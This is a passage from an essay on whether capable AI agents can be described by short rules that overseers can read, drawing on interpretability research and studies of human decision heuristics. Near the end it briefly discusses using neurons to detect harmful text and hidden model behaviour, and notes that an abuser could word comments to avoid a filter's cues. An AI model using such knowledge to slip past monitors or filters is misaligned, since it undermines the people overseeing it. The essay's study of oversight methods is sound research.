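But the theorem is about predictors that can learn *every* sequence up to some complexity, and no real agent has to do that. To learn a single sequence, a predictor never needs to be much more complex than the sequence, because it can simply contain the program that prints it, and it may be far simpler. Take a million coin tosses followed by zeros forever. The tosses make this sequence very complex, but a predictor that always predicts 0 makes about half a million mistakes and then no more. A complicated world doesn't require a complex agent if the complicated part stops mattering.

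Legg also proves that one short predictor can learn every sequence that is fast to compute, however complex, which considerably weakens the case for complexity. A sequence is fast if some program prints its *n*th symbol in fewer than 2^*n* steps from some point on. After seeing *n* symbols, the predictor runs every program of length up to *n* for 2^(*n*+1) steps and predicts the next symbol using the first program whose output matches the symbols so far. The sequences that require a complex predictor are therefore so slow to compute that nobody will ever meet one in practice.

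By the hundredth symbol, this short predictor may need around 10^60 steps for a single guess. Legg notes that the flipping argument also works for measures of complexity that count computing time, because flipping a symbol takes almost no time. By such a measure, a predictor that can handle everything has to be long or slow. A trained agent usually has to respond within seconds, so it can't make up for a short program with endless computation. That seems a better reason than the original theorem to expect agents to have long programs, though it still assumes that the agent must handle a very wide range of tasks.

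### Long-term goals require knowledge of the world

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) starts from a more realistic kind of capability. The environment has a finite number of states, and the probability of each next state depends only on the current state and the agent's action. The agent sees which state it is in and can get from any state to any other. It receives a goal, such as "clean the kitchen, then the living room, then return to the charger". The depth of a goal is the number of subgoals it contains, which is three in this example. The agent has failure rate *δ* if its chance of success on every goal up to a given depth is at least 1 − *δ* times the best possible chance.

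The theorem states that anyone can work out the environment's probabilities from such an agent's choices alone. Suppose a robot faces a sticky door that opens on 30 percent of pushes. The robot has to push it ten times, and its first action is a bet on whether the door will open at most *r* times or more than *r* times. With *r* = 2, "at most" has a 38 percent chance, so a good agent bets on "more than". With *r* = 3, "at most" has a 65 percent chance, so it bets on that. An observer who sees the bet switch at 3 out of 10 can infer the probability of 0.3 without looking inside the robot's network.

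More pushes give a finer estimate. For a transition with true probability *P*, an agent competent up to goal depth *n* gives an estimate whose error is at most

√( 2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − *δ*)) ).

| True probability | Failure rate | Goal depth | Largest possible error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 51 | 0.10 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 51 | 0.14 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 201 | 0.05 |
| 0.01 | 0 | 51 | 0.02 |

For the first row, 2 × 0.5 × 0.5 is 0.5, dividing by 50 gives 0.01, and the square root is 0.1. Even an agent that succeeds only half as often as it could must therefore know the odds fairly well. In the last row, the error of 0.02 is twice the probability itself, so an agent can do well at all these goals without knowing how likely rare events are.

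Richens and colleagues also tried the method on agents they had trained in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. The agents failed completely at some goals at every depth tested, so the theorem guaranteed nothing. The method still recovered the probabilities with a low average error, which shrank at about the rate in the formula as the agents mastered longer goals.

The result doesn't hold for agents that only try to bring about the next state. To do this optimally, an agent needs to know which action is most likely to work, but not how likely. Richens and colleagues prove that even a perfect agent of this kind may reveal nothing about the probabilities. All the contests in which a few cues did well consisted of single decisions like these, such as which school has the higher dropout rate or which patient is ill. A rule for such decisions can work without a model of what happens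 next, unlike a rule for getting through fifty steps in a row with a choice of routes.

### Hidden states, chance and memory

The 2025 theorem assumed that the agent sees everything and never randomises. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, removes both assumptions, provided the failure rate is below one half. This limit is needed because an agent that tossed a coin over every either-or goal would reach half the best possible success rate and reveal nothing. The new error bound is looser. For a probability of 0.5 and a goal depth of 101, it is 0.11 for an agent that always achieves the best possible success rate and 0.18 for one with a failure rate of 0.4. Cifuentes also shows that, for agents that don't randomise, much simpler goals with only two alternatives are enough.

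The extension even covers agents that can't observe anything, because the test goals set no deadline. An agent that wanders at random will eventually push the door ten times, so it only has to get the initial bet right. Cifuentes points out that the goals refer to the real state of the world, so the agent may achieve one without noticing. If the goals referred only to what the agent observes, an agent that always observed the same thing could perform perfectly without knowing any of the probabilities.

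In *What Capable Agents Must Know*, Nayebi (2026) uses bets on future observations to derive a result about memory. For example, two corridors might look the same, but the charger is on the left with probability 0.9 in one and on the right with probability 0.9 in the other. A robot that remembers how it got there can succeed 90 percent of the time. A robot whose memory doesn't distinguish the two histories will succeed 50 percent of the time on average, so it loses 44 percent of what it could have achieved. An agent with a much smaller average loss on such pairs must therefore have a memory that distinguishes the histories. This argument requires good performance only on average, whereas the 2025 theorem requires it on every goal.

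Nayebi also says that such theorems cannot show that an agent must track distinctions its tasks never test. How much an agent must know depends on the range of goals it is actually required to achieve.

### How complex does that make the agent?

The inference from containing a model of the world to being complex relies on the method for extracting the model being short and working for every agent. An agent's program plus this method amounts to a description of its environment, accurate to within the error bound. So the agent can't be much simpler than the simplest description of its environment at that level of accuracy.

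A capable agent may still have a very simple description. Suppose a robot moves on an empty grid of a thousand by a thousand squares, where every move works. A full table of transitions between its million states would have trillions of entries, nearly all of them zero, but the rule "each move takes you one square in that direction" replaces the table. The robot can get to any square by checking whether the target is to its left or right and whether it is above or below. To visit a list of fifty squares, it also needs only a pointer to the next one. The robot's policy contains a perfect model of its world and is still only a few lines long.

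An agent with just one goal needs even less information. Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026), in *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, find that a policy that is optimal for one fixed reward provides exactly *n* log₂ *m* bits of information about an environment with *n* states and *m* actions, assuming no prior knowledge of that environment. An environment as large as the one in the experiment, with 20 states and five actions, has 1,900 independent transition probabilities. The optimal policy for a single reward provides only about 46 bits of information about them.

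This result also supports the case for complexity in another way. A table that lists one of *m* actions for each of *n* states takes *n* log₂ *m* bits to write down, the same number as before. Harwood and colleagues prove that if every environment is equally likely, every possible table is equally likely to be the best policy. Most of these tables have no shorter description, because there are too few short programs to describe them all. Fewer than one table in a thousand can be shortened by more than ten bits. In a typical random world, the best agent is therefore irreducibly complex in any vocabulary, even if it has only one goal. With a million states and five actions, its policy takes about 2.3 million bits.

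Few people would call such a world realistic. Its states have nothing in common, so learning what to do in one doesn't help an agent in the next. Real environments have regularities, which make learning possible, and each regularity may allow a shorter policy.

Even in the random world, individual decisions aren't complicated, though the full decision tree is. Twenty yes/no questions are enough to single out one state in a million, so no decision depends on more than twenty cues. An overseer could follow any one decision in a minute, but the whole tree would still have a million leaves.

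### Chess, from four pieces to the full board

Chess has simple rules and no element of chance, so it is a good test of whether a simple environment leads to a simple agent. *Induction of Decision Trees* (Quinlan, 1986) describes ID3, a program that grows decision trees. ID3 came out of a challenge by the AI researcher Donald Michie to tell whether the side with a king and a knight was lost within a fixed number of moves against a king and a rook. The program puts the cue that most reduces uncertainty about the answer at the top of the tree, then does the same in each branch.

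In one of Quinlan's tests, 1.4 million chess positions were described by 49 yes/no cues. Many positions had identical answers, so there were only 715 different combinations. A tree that classified all 715 correctly had about 150 nodes. Trees grown from a random fifth of the combinations classified over 84 percent of the others correctly, while always giving the more common answer would have scored about 65 percent. In a simpler domain, a tree of 48 nodes was enough for 1,987 combinations, and trees grown from a fifth of them classified 98 percent of the rest correctly.

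This is some support for short rules, since a tree of 150 nodes has around 75 leaves and, if it is reasonably balanced, needs six or seven checks for a typical position. But most of the compression came from the 49 cues, which people had to invent before ID3 started. Those cues reduced the number of positions by a factor of almost 2,000. The tree also only settles a narrow yes/no question and doesn't choose a move. Chess experts later used a version of ID3 to produce readable rules for king and pawn against king and rook. They split the problem into smaller ones, and the rules solved positions that strong players found difficult. Nobody has extended this approach to the whole game, with up to 32 pieces and something like 10^44 possible positions.

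In *Grandmaster-Level Chess Without Search* (2024), Ruoss and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained a transformer, the type of network behind chatbots, to imitate the evaluations of Stockfish, a leading chess program. Stockfish examines a huge number of continuations before it moves. The transformer used only the current position and its possible moves, and reached a blitz rating of 2895 against people on Lichess, a chess website. It had 270 million adjustable numbers, and versions with 136 million and 9 million were weaker. This fits the idea that a predictor has to be long or slow, since the network replaced some of Stockfish's computing time with size.

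However, the size of a network is a poor guide to how much complexity the task requires, because a working network shows only that nothing larger is necessary. Later in 2024, Monroe and Chalmers reported in *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* that a network with a better way of representing the board matched this performance with about a thirtieth of the computation.

A study of another strong chess network suggests why a short list of cues would be hard to find. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024), Jenner and colleagues examined the network of Leela Chess Zero, a program that learned by playing against itself. They could read the best move two turns ahead from the network's internal activity with 92 percent accuracy on a set of difficult puzzles. A cue like "this sacrifice leads to mate in three" may settle the decision on its own, but someone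 who has only the position on the board must calculate to find out whether it holds. A decision tree that uses this cue leaves out that calculation, which is the hard part.

### Short descriptions that are no use for reading

A perfect chess player has a shorter description than any of these networks, even a mediocre one, so it is simpler in Kolmogorov's sense. A programmer needs only a few hundred lines of code to list the legal moves, follow every possible continuation to the end of the game, and pick the move with the best guaranteed result. But no computer will ever finish running that program from the opening position, and nobody can use it to find out what the perfect player would do on move 12.

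A self-play agent can be described briefly by its training program and random seed, but this description has the same drawback. If someone runs the program with seeds 1 and 2, the descriptions of the two agents differ by a single character, but the agents may well choose different moves in thousands of positions. An overseer cannot tell from the descriptions which positions those are.

If a hospital removed the ST check from the coronary care tree, only the 33 patients with an ST change could be assigned a different bed. Removing a line from a training program might leave the agent playing exactly as before or barely able to play, and usually the only way to find out would be to retrain it.

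## The case that agents are made of many simple rules

A trained network may be made of parts that are each easy to describe, even if the whole network has no short description. The board game Othello illustrates how this could work. Two players place black and white discs on an eight-by-eight board. A move is legal if it fills an empty square and traps a straight line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own. The trapped discs then change to the player's colour.

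A programmer can write this rule in a few lines, with a loop that walks outwards from a square in each of the eight directions. Without loops, using only cues about the contents of particular squares, the programmer has to list every line separately. One entry would be that a move to C1 is legal if C1 is empty, C2 holds an opponent's disc and C3 holds the player's own. With one entry for each square, direction and length, the list has 960 entries, or 16 per square on average. (The four central squares need none, because they are full from the start.)

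Each entry is about as simple as the coronary care tree. Nobody could hold all 960 in mind, but the entries work independently. If one line traps some discs, the move is legal whatever the rest of the board looks like. An overseer can therefore check the entries one by one or look up only those for a particular square. Parity can't be split up like this, because no part of it gives any information about the answer.

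The middle view is that capable networks resemble the list of 960 entries more than either parity or a tree with three cues. The evidence comes from researchers who fitted rules to parts of a network instead of one tree to a whole policy.

### Rules inside an Othello network

OthelloGPT is a transformer with 25 million parameters. It learned to predict legal next moves from random legal games, written as lists of moves. Nobody gave it the rules or showed it a board, yet its predictions are legal more than 99 percent of the time. Researchers found that it represents the board internally. From about halfway through the network, a linear formula can read off whether each square is empty, holds the current player's piece or holds the opponent's, with over 99 percent accuracy.

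In 2024 a small team concluded that the network works out the board with a "bag of heuristics", many independent rules that each cover a few squares. In *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025) trace one of these rules to a single neuron, the basic unit of a network. If the opponent has just played A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, the neuron marks B4, C4 and D4 as the opponent's. This is often right, because a move to A4 tends to trap discs along that row. But the neuron doesn't check whose discs are on B4 and C4, so it is sometimes wrong and other parts of the network have to correct it. They also found neurons in later layers that respond to particular lines that make a move legal.

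Singh and colleagues, two of whom had worked on the 2024 report, automated the search. For each neuron, they grew a decision tree to predict how strongly the neuron responds to a position. Each tree could use any of 320 yes/no cues about what is on each square, which move came last and which discs it flipped. No path checked more than four cues, so a tree had at most 16 leaves.

They measured the fit by *R*², the share of the variation in a neuron's activity that its tree accounts for. In layer 5 (the eight layers are numbered from 0), 913 of the 2,048 neurons (45 percent) had an *R*² above 0.7. These neurons follow their trees closely but not exactly, as a tree just above the threshold leaves almost 30 percent of the variation unexplained. The limit of four checks may explain some of the poorer fits. A line with three enemy discs takes five checks: one for the empty square, three for the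 enemy discs and one for the player's own disc at the far end. Of the 960 lines, 428 are at least that long.

A tree can match a neuron's activity without capturing what the rest of the network uses it for. Singh and colleagues therefore replaced the well-fitted neurons in several layers at once with the trees' predictions. The network still predicted legal moves accurately, but its accuracy dropped sharply when they removed the same neurons or held them at their average activity. This is good evidence that the trees capture what matters about those neurons. It is still far from replacing the network with rules, because all the other neurons kept running. The trees also received the true contents of the board, which the network has to work out from the list of moves.

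The researchers also tested whether the neurons do the specific jobs their trees describe. For each of the 60 playable squares, they picked two lines that can make a move there legal, such as a diagonal and a row. They switched off the neurons whose trees respond to one line, then compared positions where only that line made the move legal with positions where only the other did.

| Positions where the move's probability fell below | Line whose neurons were off | Other line |
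|---|---|---|
| 1% of its original value, all 60 squares | 5.8% | 1.5% |
| 1% of its original value, 48 outer squares | 7.7% | 0.8% |
| 10% of its original value, 48 outer squares | 34.4% | 7.9% |

The damage is clearly concentrated where the trees predict it. But in about two-thirds of the positions, even on the outer squares, the move kept more than a tenth of its probability after every neuron that was supposed to detect the line was silenced. Singh and colleagues infer that there are "other prediction mechanisms that we are missing". They mention one candidate from later work on the same network: circuits that carry changes of ownership from one move to the next and don't follow rules of this kind. Other computations may be spread over groups of neurons, and a tree fitted to one neuron at a time would miss them.

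Zhang (2026), in *Interpreting Othello-Playing Transformers via Sparse Dictionary Learning*, looked for rules in *features* rather than neurons. Many neurons seem to respond to several unrelated things, and a common remedy is to train an auxiliary network that re-expresses a layer's activity as a much larger set of features, only a few of which are active at any time. Zhang trained a transformer on a smaller, six-by-six board, with an internal state of 128 numbers at each step, and expanded each layer into 8,192 features. Zhang used both transcoders, which replace a layer's neurons, and sparse autoencoders, which reconstruct the state passed from layer to layer. Inserting either into the transformer barely reduced its accuracy.

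Zhang then fitted trees that predict when each feature is active. The standard was an F1 score above 0.99, which allows very few misses or false alarms. The share of the transcoder's features that met it fell from 58.1 percent in layer 0 to 1.8 percent in layer 5, and the autoencoder's share fell from 35.8 to 6.8 percent.

To find out why, Zhang compared the single trees with random forests, which can express far more complicated rules. For over 70 percent of features, the single tree was enough, though by a standard that must have been much looser than 0.99. For another 13 to 20 percent, neither method gave an adequate description using the cues Zhang had written down. So the main obstacle was a lack of suitable cues, which larger trees would not have fixed. Quinlan's chess trees were small because people had found good cues before the program started.

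The two Othello studies' results differ on where in the network simple rules fit best. Singh and colleagues found the best fits in layers 5 and 6 and left out layer 7, which simple rules did not explain. Zhang's fits get steadily worse with depth. The studies used different boards, units and standards, so neither is enough to conclude that simple rules are concentrated at one end of a network.

### Rules that add up to an answer

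Othello may be a special case, because the game consists of rules about squares. Arithmetic is a harder test for the middle view. Schoolchildren learn a short procedure for subtraction that works on numbers of any length, so a network could in principle learn one too, instead of thousands of separate rules.

In an early study, *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024), Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues tested four language models, mainly Llama3-8B, on prompts such as "226 − 68 =". One neuron in Llama3-8B is active when the answer to a subtraction lies between 150 and 180, and it raises the score of every number in that range. Other neurons respond, for example, to an even first number or to a number within certain limits. None of them singles out the correct answer, 158, but each adds a little to its score, and together they raise it above the scores of the other numbers.

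About 200 neurons in each of 16 layers were enough for one kind of calculation. A program sorted 91 percent of these 3,200 neurons into types that people can recognise, counting a neuron as a match if its activity overlapped with the type's pattern by at least 60 percent. Switching off all neurons of one type lowered accuracy on the prompts that fit the type by 29 points on average, from about 95 percent, and lowered it less on other prompts.

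The prompts the model answered incorrectly matched slightly more of the neurons' patterns than the prompts it answered correctly, though Nikankin and colleagues had suspected that it fails when too few of its rules apply. When it answered incorrectly, the neurons contributed less in total to the correct number. Someone who inspected each rule separately could find them all sensible and still fail to predict the mistake.

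This makes arithmetic rules harder to use than the list of Othello lines. An Othello move is legal if any one line is complete, but no single arithmetic rule determines the answer, which depends on a sum across the rules. The arithmetic rules work like a majority vote, which a decision tree can copy only at enormous size, so a network can consist entirely of simple rules and still have no readable tree.

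The models in this study date from 2021 to 2024 and read a number such as 226 as a single symbol, whereas the procedure taught in schools works on separate digits. Nikankin and colleagues acknowledge that models that read numbers digit by digit might calculate differently.

A newer study found a much smaller set of rules behind a similar task. Sasaki, Kamoda and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics*, asked seven language models with 4 to 32 billion adjustable numbers questions like "Which is larger, 110 cm or 1.2 m?" The correct method is to convert both lengths to the same unit. The sign of this margin then gives the answer:

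log 110 − log 1.2 + log 0.01 − log 1 ≈ −0.04.

The margin is negative, so 1.2 m is larger, and it is close to zero, so the lengths are nearly equal. The models answered well when the margin was large and made many more mistakes as it approached zero. The researchers suspected that the models were weighing two cruder cues, which side has the larger numeral and which side has the larger unit, although a model that converts units properly might also make mistakes on close cases.

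They tested this with surrogates, simple linear formulas that predict how strongly a model prefers one answer to the other. Each surrogate used a different set of cues. The figures below are the *R*² of the predictions for one model, Qwen3-4B-Base, on metric lengths. A case counts as close if the lengths differ by a factor of less than about 1.6.

| What the surrogate uses | All cases | Close cases |
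|---|---|---|
| The correct margin | 0.690 | 0.022 |
| Both lengths in the same unit, in coarse steps | 0.713 | 0.027 |
| Which numeral is larger and which unit is larger | 0.817 | 0.763 |
| Differences in numeral and unit, in coarse steps | 0.836 | 0.749 |
| All the heuristic cues tried | 0.886 | 0.687 |

The correct margin explains the model's preference fairly well over all cases, since almost any sensible cue points to the right answer in easy ones. In close cases it explains practically nothing. If two metric lengths are nearly equal but their units differ, the one with the smaller unit must have the larger numeral, so the two crude cues, unit size and numeral size, always conflict. In these cases, the direction of each cue alone explains about three-quarters of the variation in the model's preference. Adding all the other cues improves the fit overall but makes it worse in these cases.

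Sasaki and colleagues also intervened inside the models. They located the parts of the internal activity that correspond to the difference in numerals and the difference in units, replaced them with activity from other questions, and checked whether the answer changed as predicted. This worked better than the same procedure with the converted lengths, which also steered the answer better than chance. The models gave short answers without written reasoning, so the finding may not extend to models that convert the units step by step first. The tests also compare only the explanations the researchers thought of.

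This result is encouraging for an overseer. Although the network has four billion parameters, two cues predict much of its behaviour on this question, including many of its mistakes. The cues combine in a weighted sum, as in the linear models that psychologists have compared with take-the-best.

### Sixteen internal cues for a text classifier

Comparing lengths is an artificial task with obvious cues. Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *J-Miner*, attempted something closer to what an overseer might need, with language models that other researchers would use as filters for spam or toxic comments. Each of these models reads a text and gives a label. J-Miner extracts a short rule that predicts the label from cues inside the model, in four steps:

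1. While the model reads a text, translate its internal state into words. The translation method, the Jacobian lens, estimates which words the state would push the model towards if it had to produce one. Keep the highest-scoring words at each position in the text and in each of the chosen layers, and discard any that name the task or the labels.
2. Turn each word into a yes/no variable, which is yes if the word came up anywhere while the model was reading. The variable *bad*, for instance, can be yes for a text that never contains "bad".
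3. Rank the variables by how differently they behave in the two classes. If *cash* comes up in 70 percent of the messages that the model labels as spam and in 10 percent of the others, its score is 60 points. Keep the best one, or the best 16.
4. Fit a rule that predicts the model's label from these variables. It can be a scorecard, which gives each variable a positive or negative weight and adds them up, or a logical formula with at most five conditions. Then test it on new texts.

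(The percentages in step 3 are invented.) For the input "the 1st twilight is soooo bad", the scorecard adds a positive contribution from *amazing*, which the lens reads at "soooo", and larger negative ones from *bad* and *worse*. The total is negative, which matches the model's output.

Across six tasks with two labels each, a rule with one variable gave the same label as the model in an average of 76.7 percent of new cases. With two variables, the average rose to 81.1 percent, and with sixteen, to 88.8 percent. This agreement, or fidelity, varied a great deal between tasks. The table gives the fidelity of several rules for each task, in percent.

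| Task | More common label | 16 words from the text | 16 internal variables | Formula with up to 5 conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text-message spam | 50.0 | 92.3 | 98.3 | 98.0 |
| Formality | 51.5 | 78.7 | 95.3 | 94.0 |
| Toxicity | 57.2 | 61.0 | 90.5 | 89.5 |
| Film reviews | 52.2 | 69.8 | 89.5 | 83.3 |
| Sentiment | 56.2 | 62.3 | 84.3 | 81.8 |
| Sarcasm | 54.8 | 66.3 | 75.0 | 69.3 |

Spam is easy enough to detect that a list of literal words is almost sufficient. On the other tasks, the internal variables do much better than the same number of words. On three tasks, Gao and colleagues also proved how few variables a scorecard needs to reach 90 percent fidelity on the texts used to build it. The minimum is one for spam, two for toxicity and three for formality. They checked every single variable and every pair, because finding the minimum quickly becomes impractical for larger sets.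 These minimums apply to variables from this particular lens, but compact rules don't depend on the lens. Two other ways of reading the internal state gave slightly higher fidelity on average.

These numbers would be familiar to psychologists who study fast-and-frugal trees, but they measure fidelity to a neural network rather than accuracy on a task. The networks are also small. The main experiments used classifiers with 0.8 billion parameters, and the largest had about 4 billion. Each classifier makes one judgement about one text, which is very different from acting as an agent over hundreds of steps.

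The rules also predict the classifier least well when it is wrong, which is when an overseer would most want help. The classifier mislabeled 281 of the test cases, and the 16-variable rules gave the same wrong label in only 66.2 percent of them, missing about 95 mistakes. Rules based on literal words predicted 50.9 percent of the mistakes. Gao and colleagues then kept the same variables but refitted the weights to the correct labels instead of the classifier's, and the new rules still made 63.7 percent of the classifier's mistakes. The shared mistakes therefore seem to come mostly from the variables, which led both the rules and the classifier to the wrong label, and very little from copying how the classifier weighs them.

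The dictionary meaning of a variable's name, such as *hate*, is only a hint about what the network responds to. Just 9.8 percent of the activations occurred in texts that contained the word itself. Rules restricted to those activations reached only 63.3 percent fidelity, and excluding those activations hardly changed fidelity. In one toxic comment, the lens detected *hate* at the words "dark" and "shameless". Deleting those two words changed the classifier's verdict, but deleting two randomly chosen words, "won" and "best", did not. In general, deleting the words behind the strongest variable moved the classifier in the predicted direction more often than random deletions did, by 12 percentage points on average.

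### Does a neuron have one main job?

A rule based on internal cues is only as clear as the cues, and interpretability researchers disagree about where to find clear ones. Neurons would be the most convenient place to look, because using them requires no extra training. But for years most of the field thought individual neurons mixed too many unrelated things to be clear cues. One well-known neuron in an image network responded to both cat faces and car fronts. In 2023, an OpenAI project could make sense of only about 1.7 percent of the neurons in a language model.

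Nick Cammarata of Goodfire, who started that project, had earlier helped to establish the tangled picture, but retracted it in October 2026 in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. The essay treats a neuron's strongly positive and strongly negative activity as two separate poles. Cammarata estimates that in the language model Qwen3-32B, about 90 percent of poles have one main job, another 7 percent have two related jobs, and researchers don't yet understand 2 to 4 percent. Many neurons that seem to mix unrelated jobs developed in small steps. One began by detecting the letters "iy", then came to detect "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

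Cammarata describes the audits as preliminary, and the 90 percent figure depends on judgement calls. Someone has to decide how much weak activity to ignore, because it widens a neuron's apparent range. They also have to decide what counts as one job, such as whether an idiom in two languages is one job or two.

Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, a study from Anthropic's fellowship programme, get around some of this by examining what a neuron adds to the model's output rather than what activates it. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B responds to prompts about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and about the author of the fourth Gospel, and in both cases it adds "John". Neurons added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 percent or fewer of the cases sampled. But a neuron like the "John" one has several triggers for its one effect,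 and someone who works back from effects to causes to find rules still has to list those triggers.

Goodfire's technical follow-up, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), reported firmer tests on a different model. AI agents wrote a short description of each neuron studied, and another model used it to judge whether the neuron would respond to a passage. These judgments were 95 percent accurate when the alternative was random text, though telling apart two closely related passages would be harder. Tigges and colleagues also found that setting the weakest 92.2 percent of activations to zero raised the model's prediction error by only 2.9 percent. They accept that some neurons mix unrelated things.

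The evidence above does not show how many rules there are. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons a model must keep at each token (a word or piece of a word) to prevent its error from rising by more than the same 2.9 percent. Across 23 models, the share of neurons needed generally fell as models in the same family got larger, but the number rose. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9 percent in the smallest model to 21.5 percent in the largest, while the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. Even if each of those 286,000 neurons had a single job and a perfect one-line description, an overseer reading one line per second would need more than three days to read the descriptions for one token.

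The count is much lower for a narrow question. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, studied how Llama 3.1 8B chooses between "is" and "are" after a subject such as "the parents". When they held all but about 200 of the model's more than 450,000 neurons at their average activity, its preference for the right verb was almost unchanged. Without those 200, the preference almost disappeared. An overseer with a specific worry may therefore have hundreds of rules to read, but a rulebook for the entire model would be too long for anyone to read.

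The two findings are consistent with each other and fit the middle view rather well. Most parts seem simple, though "most" and "simple" both depend on thresholds, and larger models have more parts.

### The network behind the cues

Even if all of this is right, a sceptic can object that a short rule over internal cues leaves the hard part, computing the cues, unexplained. The scorecard for toxic comments has only 16 weights and a constant, but so far it relies on a neural network to work out whether *hate* is active. In the extreme case, an overseer could use the classifier's own output as the only cue. The rule would then have one check and match the classifier perfectly, but it would explain nothing. J-Miner excludes the names of the labels to avoid this, yet a cue like *bad* is already close to a negative verdict. The Othello trees also leave the computation of their cues unexplained,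 because they take the board state as given.

Gao and colleagues provide a rough measure of how much the rule leaves out. They kept the 16-variable rules and trained a separate network to work out the variables directly from the text. The network has 33 million adjustable numbers, about 1/24 as many as the original classifier and about two million times as many as the rule. With the network's variables, the rules matched the classifier's labels in 91.1 percent of cases, more often than they did with the classifier's own variables. But the network got all 16 variables right in only 18.4 percent of cases. When Gao and colleagues also trained it to match the classifier's labels, agreement rose to 93.3 percent and the variables became less accurate. So a surrogate can agree with a classifier more often while reproducing its cues less accurately.

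One response is to explain the cues as well, by tracing them back through the network. Arora and colleagues did this for questions that name a city and ask for the capital of its state. Small groups of neurons work out the state from the city, and later groups use the state to find the capital. Changing the activity of the neurons that represent the state changes the model's answer. Each step is understandable, but it depends on earlier steps that also have to be explained. As these are added, the explanation grows towards the size of the full network, so it is no longer a short rule, even though its parts are simple.

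The other response is that an overseer may not need to know how the cues come about. To use the decision tree, the physicians in Michigan checked the electrocardiogram for a change in the ST segment. They needed to know what the reading meant and how often it was wrong, but not how to build an electrocardiograph. Similarly, an overseer with access to a model's internal activity could watch for a few cues and step in when a worrying combination appears.

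Some evidence comes from *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), which used neurons to detect harmful text. It selected the neurons by their descriptions and their contributions to the output, without training on labelled examples. The neurons generally did better than keyword search but usually worse than classifiers trained for the purpose. Such neurons also helped an auditor find behaviour that someone had deliberately hidden in a model.

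The comparison with the electrocardiogram holds only if the cue has a known meaning and a known error rate, including on inputs unlike those used to test it. Someone has to establish both for a cue with a name like *hate* that responds to "dark" and "shameless". In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, a reply to the Goodfire work, testingthewaters (2026) recalls that researchers took up this kind of interpretability partly to anticipate harmful behaviour in situations nobody has seen. A rule over cues helps with that only as far as the cues stay reliable in those situations.

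Software can check every input to the rule, because 16 yes/no variables have only 65,536 combinations. It could prove, for instance, that the scorecard never passes a comment when *hate* and two other variables are active. But this wouldn't show which comments activate those variables, and someone trying to get an abusive comment past the filter will look for wording that doesn't activate them.

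## Whether human decisions reduce to a few cues

Psychologists who want to explain a person's decisions usually can't inspect individual neurons, so they fit rules to the choices alone. An overseer without access to an agent's internals would have to do the same. Researchers have studied people this way for longer than any other capable learner. The prediction contests don't show how people decide, because a rule like take-the-best can be accurate at picking the larger of two cities even if nobody uses it.

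### Bail decisions in two courts

Some of the best-known evidence that professionals rely on few cues comes from judges' bail decisions. *Psychological Models of Professional Decision Making* (Dhami, 2003) compared two models of these decisions in two courts. One weighed and combined all the relevant information, as due process requires. The other, a fast-and-frugal tree called the matching heuristic, goes down a short list of warning signs, predicts the punitive decision at the first one that applies, and otherwise predicts that the judge will grant bail. The matching heuristic predicted the decisions better in both courts.

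The warning signs were earlier decisions by the police, the prosecution and the previous bench. The judges mostly followed these decisions, which Dhami calls "passing the buck". The earlier decisions had no significant relation to the characteristics of the case. So the rule was short partly because it left out how the police and prosecutors had reached their decisions, much as a scorecard over a network's internal cues leaves out how the network computes them.

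*Simply criminal* reports that the matching heuristic also predicted burglars' judgments of whether a home was occupied, and predicted them better than a rule that weights and adds all the cues. Burglars seem to choose their cues better, since their most important cue, whether a vehicle was present, was also the best guide to whether anyone was home.

Researchers dispute what such a fit proves. Bröder (2002), in *Bailing and jailing the unknown way*, applied the procedure from an earlier bail study by Dhami and Ayton to simulated data and showed that the procedure's conclusions about people's strategies were not valid. One problem was that the number of cues could vary in the matching heuristic, while its rival always used all of them.

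Leiser and Schatzberg (2008), in *On the complexity of traffic judges' decisions*, tried to compare the matching heuristic and the weighing model more fairly, using 639 sentences by two Israeli traffic judges. Letting the weighing model choose its number of cues did not improve its fit. The matching heuristic's rule for deciding which answer counts as a warning sign mattered more. Suppose the judges punished 300 of 400 men severely, and 90 of 100 women. Dhami's version picks the answer with the larger number of severe punishments, so it treats being a man as the warning sign, even though the judges punished a larger share of women severely. With this version, the matching heuristic did significantly worse than a well-built weighing model. When Leiser and Schatzberg used proportions instead, the two models did about equally well.

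The matching heuristic needed fewer than two cues on average to achieve this, and the weighing model needed six to nine. But this is weak support for short rules, because both models predicted poorly. Leiser and Schatzberg split the punishments into a harsher and a milder half, so a coin toss would be right 50 percent of the time. The matching heuristic was right in about 61 percent of new cases, and the weighing model did only slightly better. Some of the error may come from how they combined fines, licence suspensions and prison terms into one score, since they doubted that the judges weighted these equally.

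One of the judges also responded to combinations of cues. This judge gave a harsher sentence to 89 percent of the Arab defendants who stayed away from court and 46 percent of those who appeared. Among Jewish defendants, staying away made almost no difference. The other judge showed no such pattern, and the cues that mattered to one judge tended not to matter to the other. Neither judge would discuss how they reached their decisions.

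Even a much better fit wouldn't show that judges go through cues one at a time. Take-the-best and a weighted sum often predict the same choice, so a record of ordinary decisions may contain very few cases where their predictions differ. Researchers have to look for those cases or create them.

### Nearly ten thousand gambles

With large experiments, researchers can also measure how much of the predictable part of people's choices a simple theory misses. They can roughly estimate how much is predictable by training a flexible neural network on the same choices.

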